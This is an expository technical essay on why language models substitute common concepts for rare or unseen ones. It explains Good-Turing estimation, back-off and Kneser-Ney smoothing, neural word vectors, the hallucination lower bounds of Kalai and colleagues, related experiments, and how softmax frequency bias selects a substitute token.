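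An estimate of 0.15 from only 20 mentions is very rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the sample size. For 20 items, that is a typical error of about 0.17, which is larger than the estimate. The method also assumes independent draws, but *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* notes that animals may come in herds. Mentions in books cluster too, since an author who mentions a heron will probably mention it again on the same page. This repetition makes singletons scarcer, so the estimate will be too low for the next book.

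Larger samples do not solve this problem for longer phrases. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) applied the same estimate to part of OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. After more than ten million three-word sequences, the next one still had a significant probability of being new. Recent proofs that some errors about rare facts are unavoidable also start from the singleton rate.

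Good-Turing estimates the total probability of the unseen animals, but it doesn't provide a way to divide that total between the otter and the axolotl. To do that, a model needs some basis for assigning one unseen animal a higher probability than another.

### Back-off

Back-off gets that reason from shorter contexts. If a word never followed the full context in the corpus, the model drops the context's first word and tries again with what is left. In symbols, following Chen and Goodman,

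$$P(w \mid h) = \begin{cases} \tau(w \mid h) & \text{if } c(hw) > 0,\\[2pt] \gamma(h)\,P(w \mid h') & \text{if } c(hw) = 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the word's share after the model reduces its raw count, $h'$ is the context without its first word, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The toy corpus that contained "the computer" ten times, followed by "wrote" six times, "added" three times and "sat" once, can show the steps. Suppose these are its only mentions of a computer, and that a trigram model has to continue "the digital computer". It works as follows:

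1. The model looks up "digital computer". The phrase never occurred, so there are no counts to use.
2. It drops "digital" and looks up "computer". It subtracts 0.75 from each count, a discount that fits Church and Gale's figures well, and divides by ten. "Wrote" gets 0.525, "added" gets 0.225 and "sat" gets 0.025.
3. The subtractions leave 0.225 for words that never followed "computer". The model divides this among them according to how common they are in the corpus as a whole, so "crashed" gets a very small part of it.

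The model first dropped "digital", the word that distinguished the machine from the person. The most likely continuation is therefore "the digital computer wrote", just as it would be for a clerk. This kind of substitution can occur without a neural network.

The same steps give a sensible result for "the elderly computer". That phrase is also missing from the corpus, and dropping "elderly" leaves "computer", which is followed by "wrote". An elderly computer in an old book is still a clerk, so the continuation is right. The rule drops the most distant word in both phrases, whether or not that changes the meaning, and the counts contain no information that distinguishes the two cases.

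Many n-gram models instead use interpolation, which combines estimates from long and short contexts even when the long context has occurred. If the long context has no counts, the result is much the same, because the estimate comes only from the shorter contexts.

### Kneser-Ney and the "San Francisco" problem

Plain back-off also has a weakness that better counting can fix. Chen and Goodman give the example of "Francisco", which may be very common in a corpus even though it only ever follows "San". When a model falls back on overall frequency in an unfamiliar context, it gives "Francisco" too high a probability, because the word probably hardly ever follows anything but "San".

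Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney's correction, published in 1995, changes what the model counts at the lower levels. The number of times a word occurred no longer matters there. What matters is how many different words came before it:

$$P_{\text{continuation}}(w) = \frac{\text{number of different words that precede } w}{\text{number of different bigrams in the corpus}}.$$

Suppose "Francisco" occurs 1,000 times, always after "San", and "glasses" occurs 200 times, after 80 different words. If a model uses overall frequency to predict the next word in a new context, "Francisco" is five times as likely as "glasses". If it uses Kneser and Ney's method, which counts the different words that each word follows, "glasses" is 80 times as likely as "Francisco". The prediction after "San" hardly changes, because the model has direct counts for it. Jurafsky and Martin give the similar example of "Kong",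 which is more common than "glasses" but a poor way to finish a sentence such as "I can't see without my reading ...".

Chen and Goodman compared the main smoothing methods on corpora of many sizes, drawn from newspaper text, broadcast transcripts, telephone conversations and a mixed collection. A modified version of Kneser-Ney, with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more, gave the best predictions throughout and became the standard n-gram method.

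Kneser-Ney gives a word more probability in new contexts if it has appeared in many different ones, and less if it belongs to a single phrase. This makes "Francisco" a less likely substitute, but not "wrote", which can follow almost any person's name or job title. After "the digital computer", the model would still fall back on the words that follow "computer", and "wrote" would still be the most probable.

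### Generalising by similarity

An n-gram model can apply what it has learned about a word only to that same word, so a thousand sentences about cats don't improve its predictions about dogs. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) removed this restriction by giving each word a vector, a list of between 30 and 100 numbers, and training a network to predict the next word from the vectors of the preceding ones. The network learned the vectors and the prediction rule together.

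Bengio and colleagues give the example "The cat is walking in the bedroom". A person who has read this sentence would not be surprised by "A dog was running in a room", though the two share only the word "in". The words "cat" and "dog" tend to come before the same kinds of words, so training moves the vectors that represent them in similar directions. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so swapping one vector for a nearby one changes the probabilities only a little. Bengio and colleagues describe this as probability mass transferring from the sentence in the corpus to its neighbours. With two options for each of the six words other than "in", one observed sentence raises the probability of 63 others.

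This improved prediction. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied American English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312, 24% higher than the best neural model's 252. On 14 million words of news, the gap was 8%. Both neural results came from averaging the network's probabilities with a trigram model's, which always helped. Bengio and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds of model make errors in different places.

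The same transfer can make a false sentence more probable. Suppose a corpus contains "The cat purred on the sofa". If "dog" has a vector near "cat", then "The dog purred on the sofa" gains probability too, because the network has no separate information about which properties dogs share with cats. Any large corpus has many sentences in which dogs bark, and these largely correct the prediction. But if the corpus mentions a stoat only once, walking in a bedroom, it has little to separate the vector for "stoat" from the one for "cat". The model may then assign probability to "The stoat purred" for the same reason that it correctly assigns probability to "The stoat ran across the room".

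To save computation in their 2003 networks, Bengio and colleagues merged every word that occurred three times or fewer in the Brown corpus into a single symbol, which cut the vocabulary from 47,578 words to 16,383. If "heron", "newt" and "stoat" had each appeared once, the networks would have treated them as the same word.

Bengio and colleagues also suggested a way for a variant of their network to handle a new word. The network looks at the context, works out which known words it would have expected there, and averages their vectors, weighted by probability:

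$$C(\text{new}) = \sum_i P(i \mid \text{context})\,C(i),$$

where $C(i)$ is the vector of word $i$. If it expected "cat" with a probability of 0.6, "dog" with 0.3 and "child" with 0.1, an unfamiliar "stoat" would start out as six parts cat, three parts dog and one part child. This is a reasonable first guess, since the word probably does name something that can walk in a bedroom. It also means that, until more examples arrive, the network's predictions about the stoat come entirely from those other words.

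Current models don't need this formula, because the tokens that make up an unfamiliar word already have vectors. A model can therefore process the word, but this can make it harder to notice that the concept was missing from its training data. For example, a model trained only on old books would have learned its vectors for "digital" and "computer" from passages about fingers and about clerks who did calculations.

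### What the training loss leaves open

For each context in the corpus, training pushes down the probability of every word that did not come next. In Bengio and colleagues' network, the push is proportional to the word's current probability. When "crashed" does not follow "the computer", the push against it is over a hundred times weaker at a probability of 0.0007 than at 0.1, so a small error can take a long time to correct.

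The training loss has no term for a context that never occurs in the corpus. Because the phrase "the digital computer" never appears there, no training step compares the model's prediction after it with a real next word. The prediction depends on weights that training adjusted for other sentences. Two networks could therefore have the same loss on the corpus and give quite different continuations for the missing phrase.

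The loss is also lopsided. The divergence $D(p \parallel q)$, the part of the loss that a better model could remove, is

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of texts and $q$ is the model's. Each text counts in proportion to its true probability. A text that never occurs in reality has $p(x) = 0$ and drops out of the sum, as "crashed" did in the toy corpus.

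Suppose a sentence makes up 1% of real text, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.01% and shares the difference among other real sentences. The loss rises by about 0.036. Suppose instead that the model gets all the real sentences in the right proportions but gives 1% of its probability to gibberish. The loss rises by only 0.010, whatever the gibberish is. In the first case, if the model gave the sentence a probability of one in ten billion, the loss would rise by 0.17, and the increase has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero.

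A model that cannot tell which unseen sentences are real therefore does better on new text from the same source if it spreads its probability widely, even if some of it goes to nonsense. Developers use such text to check a model during training. The training corpus itself is less useful for telling real unseen sentences from gibberish, because neither appears in it.

### Measuring the errors in a language with known probabilities

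Nobody can check a model's probability for an English sentence against the true probability, which is unknown. LeBrun and colleagues therefore made a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2-medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText, then defined the true probability of each sequence in the language as the probability the network gave it.

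Next they drew one million sequences from this language and trained new networks on them. Some were Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and current chatbots. Another was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The researchers then drew 500,000 fresh test sequences and calculated, for each one,

$$\text{error}(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the trained model's probability and $p_L$ is the true one. A negative error means that the model underestimated the sequence.

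Both kinds of network underestimated the probability of most test sequences. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average error on sequences drawn from the language is minus the divergence, which is negative for any imperfect model. The error also grew as sequences became rarer, which is a more informative result. Rare sequences tend to be long, but the errors on long sequences were too large to be explained by small errors on each token adding up.

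After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2-medium had memorised it and gave almost exactly the right probabilities to the sequences it had trained on, both rare and common. It still made errors on the test sequences, and the gap between rare and common ones remained.

With 30 million training sequences instead of one million, GPT-2-medium's perplexity on new text from the language fell from 25.4 to 21.6, and the LSTM's fell from 36.5 to 35.0. As the data increased, the underestimation shrank at first and then levelled off for most test sequences.

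If a model gives real sequences too little probability, it must give other sequences too much. LeBrun and colleagues found excess probability in garbled strings but not in the most common sentences. They made 30 random edits in a row to each test sequence, each time swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token, which produced 15 million increasingly garbled strings. The GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million sequences estimated the strings' probability roughly correctly after a few edits, but overestimated it after more. It also overestimated the probability of strings made of randomly chosen tokens.

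This result fits the lopsided loss, under which giving some probability to nonsense adds little loss and guards against a larger one, but the experiment did not compare different losses, so it cannot show that the loss is the cause. The result also counts against a simple account of substitution in which training moves probability from rare sentences to common ones, because these networks spread probability too evenly across whole sentences. The preference for common text could come partly from decoding, since a low temperature would suppress rare real sentences along with garbled ones.

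Whether large models make the same errors is uncertain. The largest network in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, and 30 million sequences is far less data than a modern training corpus contains. The researchers did find the same pattern in GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on web text, after training them further on the artificial language. None of these models had gone through post-training.

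The artificial language isn't quite English either. In one of its sentences, a woman is in a car with "her husband, elizabeth bailey". LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that it probably has less structure than a natural language, but argue that this should have made the task easier. The networks did better on versions of the language with more random word choice, and the Transformers had the same design as the network that produced the text. If they are right, errors on real English could be worse.

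The experiment also measures rare sentences, which need not be about rare concepts. A sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke, one of LeBrun and colleagues' examples, is very unusual, but ponds and Diet Coke are both familiar. Their random edits also almost always produced broken text, and would seldom have turned a sentence about a stoat into a fluent one about a cat. The results therefore do not show how much probability a model gives to that kind of error.

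## When errors about rare facts are statistically unavoidable

Readers can spot garbled text at once, but not a wrong birthday in a fluent sentence. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts its corpus well must produce fluent falsehoods at a predictable rate.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model writes whole sentences of this kind from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because very few of the possible combinations of person, meal, place and day actually happened.

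### The premises

Kalai and Vempala used a simplified setting to show that errors remain even under ideal conditions. A model trains on $n$ documents drawn independently from a single fixed source. Each document contains at most one fact, and none contains an error. The model then writes new documents without a prompt.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the training documents helps predict. Formally, every claim that did not occur in training must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. False claims must also outnumber true ones by at least $e^s$ to one for some large $s$. This last assumption is reasonable for claims about what someone ate for lunch on Tuesday, since for each true claim there are thousands of false ones.

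The model also has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a model that generates text, Kalai and Vempala group all the claims it gives roughly the same probability, then compare each group's total probability with the group's share of the source. Suppose a model gives ten lunches a probability of 1% each. It is calibrated on that group if the ten together make up 10% of the source, even if one lunch accounts for the entire 10%.

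This kind of calibration concerns whole claims rather than individual tokens. Old trigram models were well calibrated one word at a time, but they mostly produced gibberish, so plausible falsehoods were not much of a problem.

### The bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, any model trained in this setting satisfies

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

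The hallucination rate $g(H)$, the probability that the model outputs a false claim, is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. The share of facts seen once is the singleton rate $\widehat{MF}$, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. $\mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p)$ is the miscalibration between the model's distribution $g$ and the source's distribution $p$, measured over $b$ groups. The third term shrinks as the ratio of false claims to true ones grows, and the fourth shrinks as the corpus grows.

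Suppose there are a million training documents and a million false claims for every true one. At 99% confidence, the last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.006. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19% of its claims will be false.

The proof starts from the missing mass, the share of future true statements that will be new, which the singleton rate estimates. If that share is a fifth, a calibrated model has to give about a fifth of its probability to claims it has never seen. Almost all of these claims are false, and nothing in the corpus indicates which are true, so nearly the whole fifth goes to falsehoods.

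Kalai and Vempala also describe a crude program that comes close to this minimum. It memorises the training facts, spreads a probability of $\widehat{MF}$ evenly over all unseen claims, and spreads the rest evenly over the memorised facts. The program would be a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than $\widehat{MF}$. So no proof from the same premises could give a much higher minimum.

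The bound is less useful when there are few ways to be wrong. Ignoring leap years, a birthday has only 364 false dates for each true one. At 99% confidence, this makes the third term 0.82, which cancels almost any singleton rate.

### From judging text to generating it

A later theorem covers birthdays, and also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a test. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, one of them 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

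Their proof relates generating a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, it labels the statement valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

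$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The left side is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid statements to errors. Here $\delta$ is redefined as the calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their actual share of the source.

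The factor of two comes from the way the test mixes its statements. When the model labels a false statement valid, it generates that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The same statement appears in the test with a probability of only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so each mistake of this kind adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate.

When the model labels a true statement an error, it has given that statement a low probability. But calibration requires the low-probability statements together to have the same total probability as in the source. The true ones among them can have a total of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest goes to errors. The doubling here occurs because true statements make up only half of the test.

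### The birthday example

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern a person whose birthday appears only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the corpus never gave. The inequality then works out as follows:

1. For these people the model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true ones, which are half the test.
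2. If it judges everyone else's birthday perfectly, it gets 20% × ½ = 10% of the whole test wrong.
3. Doubling this gives 20%.
4. Each question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the ratio to subtract is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

This leaves an error rate of at least 19.5%, minus the calibration gap. Putting all the probability on one date for each person would not help the model on the test, since it would still get half of these items wrong on average. A direct calculation gives almost the same rate. If a model picks dates at random for 20% of questions, those guesses make it wrong on 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all questions.

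The full theorem of Kalai and colleagues also allows for chance variation in the corpus. For a corpus of $N$ training examples with singleton rate $R$, at 99% confidence,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge R - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with $N$ is large unless the corpus is huge. With a million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a calibrated model. With 100 million, it guarantees 18%. The simpler statement that base models should get at least 20% of such birthdays wrong is therefore an approximation for very large corpora.

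### When the model may abstain

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that answers questions stored in a database, uses a calculator for calculations, and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The inequality allows for this through the calibration gap. In the birthday example, consider an assistant that correctly answers the 80% of questions its corpus covers and abstains on the other 20%. If the corpus always gives a date, the assistant's calibration gap is 0.20, the share of questions on which it outputs "I don't know" instead. Subtracting this gap lowers the minimum error rate to zero. To avoid errors, the assistant has to depart from its corpus's distribution by exactly the missing mass.

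Adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose people in the corpus give that reply to 30% of birthday questions, whoever the question is about. A model that reproduced the corpus would abstain on 30% of birthday questions whether or not it had seen the person's birthday, and it would still make up dates for the other 70% of questions about birthdays it had not seen. Its abstention rate would reflect the habits of the corpus's writers rather than what the model had learned.

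Post-training can teach a model to abstain more selectively, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the way most tests score answers discourages it.

### When facts recur or follow a pattern

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large corpus, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala make a similar argument about references to books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations when Kalai and Vempala wrote. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, which their theorem does not cover.

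A larger corpus does not necessarily have a lower singleton rate. In many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that occur exactly once stays roughly the same as the collection grows. For example, a larger corpus contains more mentions of Einstein, but also more obituaries of people who appear nowhere else in it.

The theorem does not cover facts that follow a strong pattern. A model may never have seen "17 < 252395", but it can learn the rule that makes it true. Lunches can also be predictable, if someone eats the same thing in the same place every day. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns with a factor $r$, which limits how much more likely than average any unseen claim can be. The third term of the bound is multiplied by $r$, so the bound guarantees nothing when patterns are strong.

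A model can still get such facts wrong if it is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues prove that a trigram model must make errors at least half the time when it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model sees only the two preceding words, "out of", so it can't use "she" or "he" to choose the right ending. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. A better model can eliminate this kind of error, unlike an error about a birthday missing from the training data.

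### Why training should produce calibration

A model can have a low training loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but its loss is higher than the ordinary model's by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, per document. This is a small increase for a thousand-token document, whose total surprisal might be 3,000 nats. The theorem therefore depends on calibration, not just on good prediction.

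Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a model trained on a corpus to be calibrated. Suppose the model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold. Scaling their probabilities down by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the loss. The calibration gap is the rate at which the loss changes as this scaling begins. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training should continue until the gap is small. Training should therefore not stop at the "yay" model, since outputting "yay" less often would lower its loss.

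Both papers reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showing that the base model is well calibrated and becomes less so after reinforcement learning. The chart covers multiple-choice questions, and a model can be calibrated on four options without being calibrated on every claim it might generate. Measuring that broader calibration is impractical for a real chatbot, partly because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

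### Changing the singleton rate and calibration in experiments

Researchers can measure both quantities by using artificial facts. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first trained bigram models on film facts, each a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They defined a hallucination as a plausible but false list, such as one with Christopher Nolan instead of Denis Villeneuve as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. They controlled how often each fact was repeated, trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate another 10,000.

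As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. The researchers did not test the inequality as an exact formula, because the size of each effect varied a lot between models and datasets.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated some models by adding an extra count for every word pair in a chosen subset of the training statements. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doing it for all the statements had no effect, as expected, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

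They also fine-tuned Transformers on 10,000 invented biographies. For T5-Small, an older design that reads its whole input before it writes, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The singleton rate was about 28%, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly in an ordinary run.

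The results differed for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them late made it worse, and doing both brought no improvement. The 40% reduction is therefore a poor guide to how the method would affect a chatbot. The models were also small, and the facts had a fixed structure.

Miao and Kearns think the method works by making a model more likely to output facts it has learned well and less likely to output uncertain ones. They warn that it could also make the model output the repeated facts too often. If so, the gain in accuracy comes partly from a narrower range of output.

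### Models that never output anything new

Giving up calibration helps only if the model also generates fewer new statements, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, and say that a model innovates if this rate is above zero.

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, because the training data contain no false statements. The converse is almost true. If there are at most $K$ true statements in all and $|U|$ statements the model has not seen, the chance that any particular new statement is true is at most $K/|U|$. A model that innovates therefore also hallucinates with probability at least

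$$1 - \frac{K}{|U|}.$$

For example, with 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, the probability is at least 99.9%. Das and Srivastava call this an "almost characterization" because there is a slim chance that everything new the model outputs is true. They also show that, with the same numbers, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Both results hold even if the model is not calibrated.

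Their bound is less useful for predicting a hallucination rate from the missing mass, because it divides that mass by $K+1$. With 1,000 true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the minimum rate would be 0.02%, before subtracting miscalibration and another small term. The bound does not weaken as the corpus grows, however, and it needs fewer assumptions than Kalai and Vempala's best one.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of new text closely followed the share that a human and four language models judged not to be a review. This is weak evidence about false facts, because a coherent review can still describe a meal that nobody ate.

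A model that avoided new statements would also be too limited for most uses. The result assumes that no pattern separates true unseen statements from false ones, so it does not apply when a model correctly works out a new sum. Das and Srivastava add that a model could innovate with fewer errors if developers trained it on the results of external checks of its output.

### Accuracy at the cost of breadth

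Another line of theory covers cases where there is a pattern but the examples don't determine which one. Suppose a program is given the numbers 12, 24 and 36 and has to produce more numbers from the same set. The set might be the multiples of 12, 6, 4 or 3, among others. The program can safely output 48 and 60, which belong to all of these sets. But if it outputs only multiples of 12 and the set is really the multiples of 3, it will miss three-quarters of the valid numbers.

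Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program given nothing but valid examples from an unknown language can eventually generate only valid new strings. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and a 2025 follow-up by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its examples will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

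This trade-off differs from the calibration bound because the cautious program produces new, correct numbers, which it could not do reliably with birthdays. But in both cases, it can avoid errors only by leaving out things that are true.

### Different meanings of "inevitable"

Hallucination is inevitable in a trivial sense because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every false sentence has some chance of appearing. That chance could be far too small to matter. The calibration bound is stronger because it gives a minimum hallucination rate, though only for calibrated models and arbitrary facts.

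Other researchers use "inevitable" for a result from the theory of computation. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate a 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues that the correct answers can be defined so that every possible language model gets infinitely many inputs wrong. One can see why by numbering all possible models and inputs. The correct answer to input 1 can be defined as one that model 1 does not give, the correct answer to input 2 as one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input. Better training data would make no difference, since the list includes every model that any training could produce.

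However, infinitely many inputs can still be a negligible share of actual use. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million characters, but if only one question in a billion is that long, getting them all wrong adds just one in a billion to a model's error rate. Suzuki and colleagues argue that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good data, a suitable algorithm and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. This can be true even if a model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, because the probability depends on how often those inputs occur.

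This does not contradict the calibration bound either. If the set of facts is fixed and finite, the singleton rate falls towards zero as the corpus grows, and the minimum error rate falls with it. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that training data and real-world data come from the same source, although Suzuki and colleagues describe it as being about training data that differ from the real world. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how correct answers relate to each other, so a model may not be able to work out one answer from another. In practice, it could then need a corpus that covers nearly every question people ask, and no corpus will record what everyone ate for lunch.

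### Which false statement appears

The bounds give the total probability of false statements but do not predict which false statement a model will produce. If all dates are equally likely, a model that has never seen somebody's birthday will be wrong 364 times in 365 whether it picks a date at random or always answers 1 January. Only the random choice is calibrated, but even then the theorem assumes that the wrong dates are interchangeable, which excludes any differences in frequency or wording that might make one substitute more likely than another.

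The singleton rate also covers only what a corpus missed by chance. Talkie's corpus lacked the electronic computer because its makers excluded text from after 1930, and counting singletons in older books cannot show how much new material the later ones contain. The framework also has no separate notion of truth, as Das and Srivastava explain, so it counts a statement as a fact if the source of the corpus could have produced it. By that standard, a correct description of an electronic computer would be a hallucination for talkie, and its claim that India would never be free could be a fact.

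Some substitutions are not errors under these definitions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in the answer may be true. Their theory does not count the answer as an error because nothing in the question or the answer shows which kind of phone the user meant.

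## How the substitute is selected

A substitute tends to be similar to the missing concept but more common. For example, a model asked about landlines may answer about mobile phones, but it is unlikely to answer about saucepans. This happens because the network's last step gives every token a score that depends on how well the token matches the context and how common the token is. The calibration bounds don't explain this pattern, because they don't distinguish between wrong answers.

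### Matching a state to a token

By its last step, the network has turned the context into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It also holds an output vector for each token, which is a list of the same length. To get a token's logit, it multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in the vector and adds up the results:

$$u_w = h \cdot v_w + b_w,$$

where $h$ is the state, $v_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, and $b_w$ is any advantage the token has from frequency. Some networks store $b_w$ as a separate number, while in others the advantage is built into the vectors.

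A real state has thousands of numbers, most with no simple meaning, but suppose it has only three, which stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". A user asks for a seahorse emoji, so the state is (1, 1, 1). The model has tokens for a fish emoji, a horse emoji and a car emoji, and the horse has a frequency bonus of 0.5. The fish matches on "sea" and "emoji", so its logit is 2. The horse matches on "horse" and "emoji" and has the bonus, so its logit is 2.5. The car matches only on "emoji", so its logit is 1.

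The table shows the probabilities after softmax. In the last two columns, the model also has a seahorse token.

| Token | Vector | No seahorse token | Seahorse token added | Seahorse token rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | (1, 0, 1) | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| Horse | (0, 1, 1) | 55% | 29% | 41% |
| Car | (0, 0, 1) | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Seahorse | (1, 1, 1) | – | 47% | 25% |

With no seahorse token, the model is most likely to output the horse. The fish matches the request equally well and is less likely only because it is less common. Under sampling, the model would still output the fish a third of the time.

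A seahorse token matches all three numbers, so its logit is 3 and it has the highest probability, 47%. In the last column, a rarity penalty of 1 cuts its logit to 2, and the horse is again the most probable token. Any penalty above 0.5 would have the same result. The calculation therefore produces the same substitute whether the seahorse token is missing or rare.

A better prompt can help only if a seahorse token exists. Suppose the user adds a description of the animal that doubles the "sea" and "horse" numbers, making the state (2, 2, 1). The rare seahorse token now scores 4 after its penalty, compared with 3.5 for the horse. Without a seahorse token, the same description makes the horse and the fish more likely and the car less likely, so the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

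The highest probability is also a poor sign that a token is missing. It is 55% when the seahorse token is missing and 47% when the token is present and correct. The highest logit falls from 3 to 2.5 when the token is missing, but the probabilities don't show this.

### Where the frequency advantage comes from

A preference for common tokens is not a mistake in itself. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln P(w \mid \text{context}) = \ln P(\text{context} \mid w) + \ln P(w) + \text{constant},$$

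so an ideal model would also add the logarithm of a token's frequency to a measure of how well it fits the context. A bonus of 0.5 is right if the horse emoji is about 1.65 times as common as the fish. A penalty of 1 is right if the seahorse is a little over a third as common. When the context leaves real doubt, favouring the common token makes the model right more often.

The advantage builds up during training. At each position in the corpus, training changes every output vector by a small multiple of

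$$(y_w - P(w))\,h,$$

where $y_w$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The vector of the correct token moves towards the current state, and all the others move away from it in proportion to their probabilities. A common token is often correct, so its vector moves towards many different states. A rare token's vector mostly moves away.

*J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a tool for reading GPT-2's predictions and found that one part of the tool was the same for every context. That part had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, so frequency accounts for about 43% of its variation. The correlation describes the tool, so it is only indirect evidence about the network.

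### Rare words in translation

Substitutions are easy to identify in machine translation because the source sentence names the concept that the translation should contain. Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016), in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems often mistranslated rare content words. In one of their examples, a system translated "Tunisia" as "Norway". Country names appear in similar sentences, so a network is likely to give them similar vectors. The output was fluent, so someone who read only the translation would have had no reason to doubt it.

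To fix this, they added a bilingual dictionary that gives a probability for each translation of a word. They weighted its entries by the system's attention, which measures how much each source word contributes to the next output word. Suppose 0.9 of the attention is on "Tunisia" and the dictionary gives the correct translation a probability of 0.95. The dictionary's support for that word is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If the network alone gives "Norway" 0.5 and "Tunisia" 0.1, and the dictionary gives "Norway" no support, averaging the two sources gives "Tunisia" about 0.48 and "Norway" 0.25, so the system chooses the correct word.

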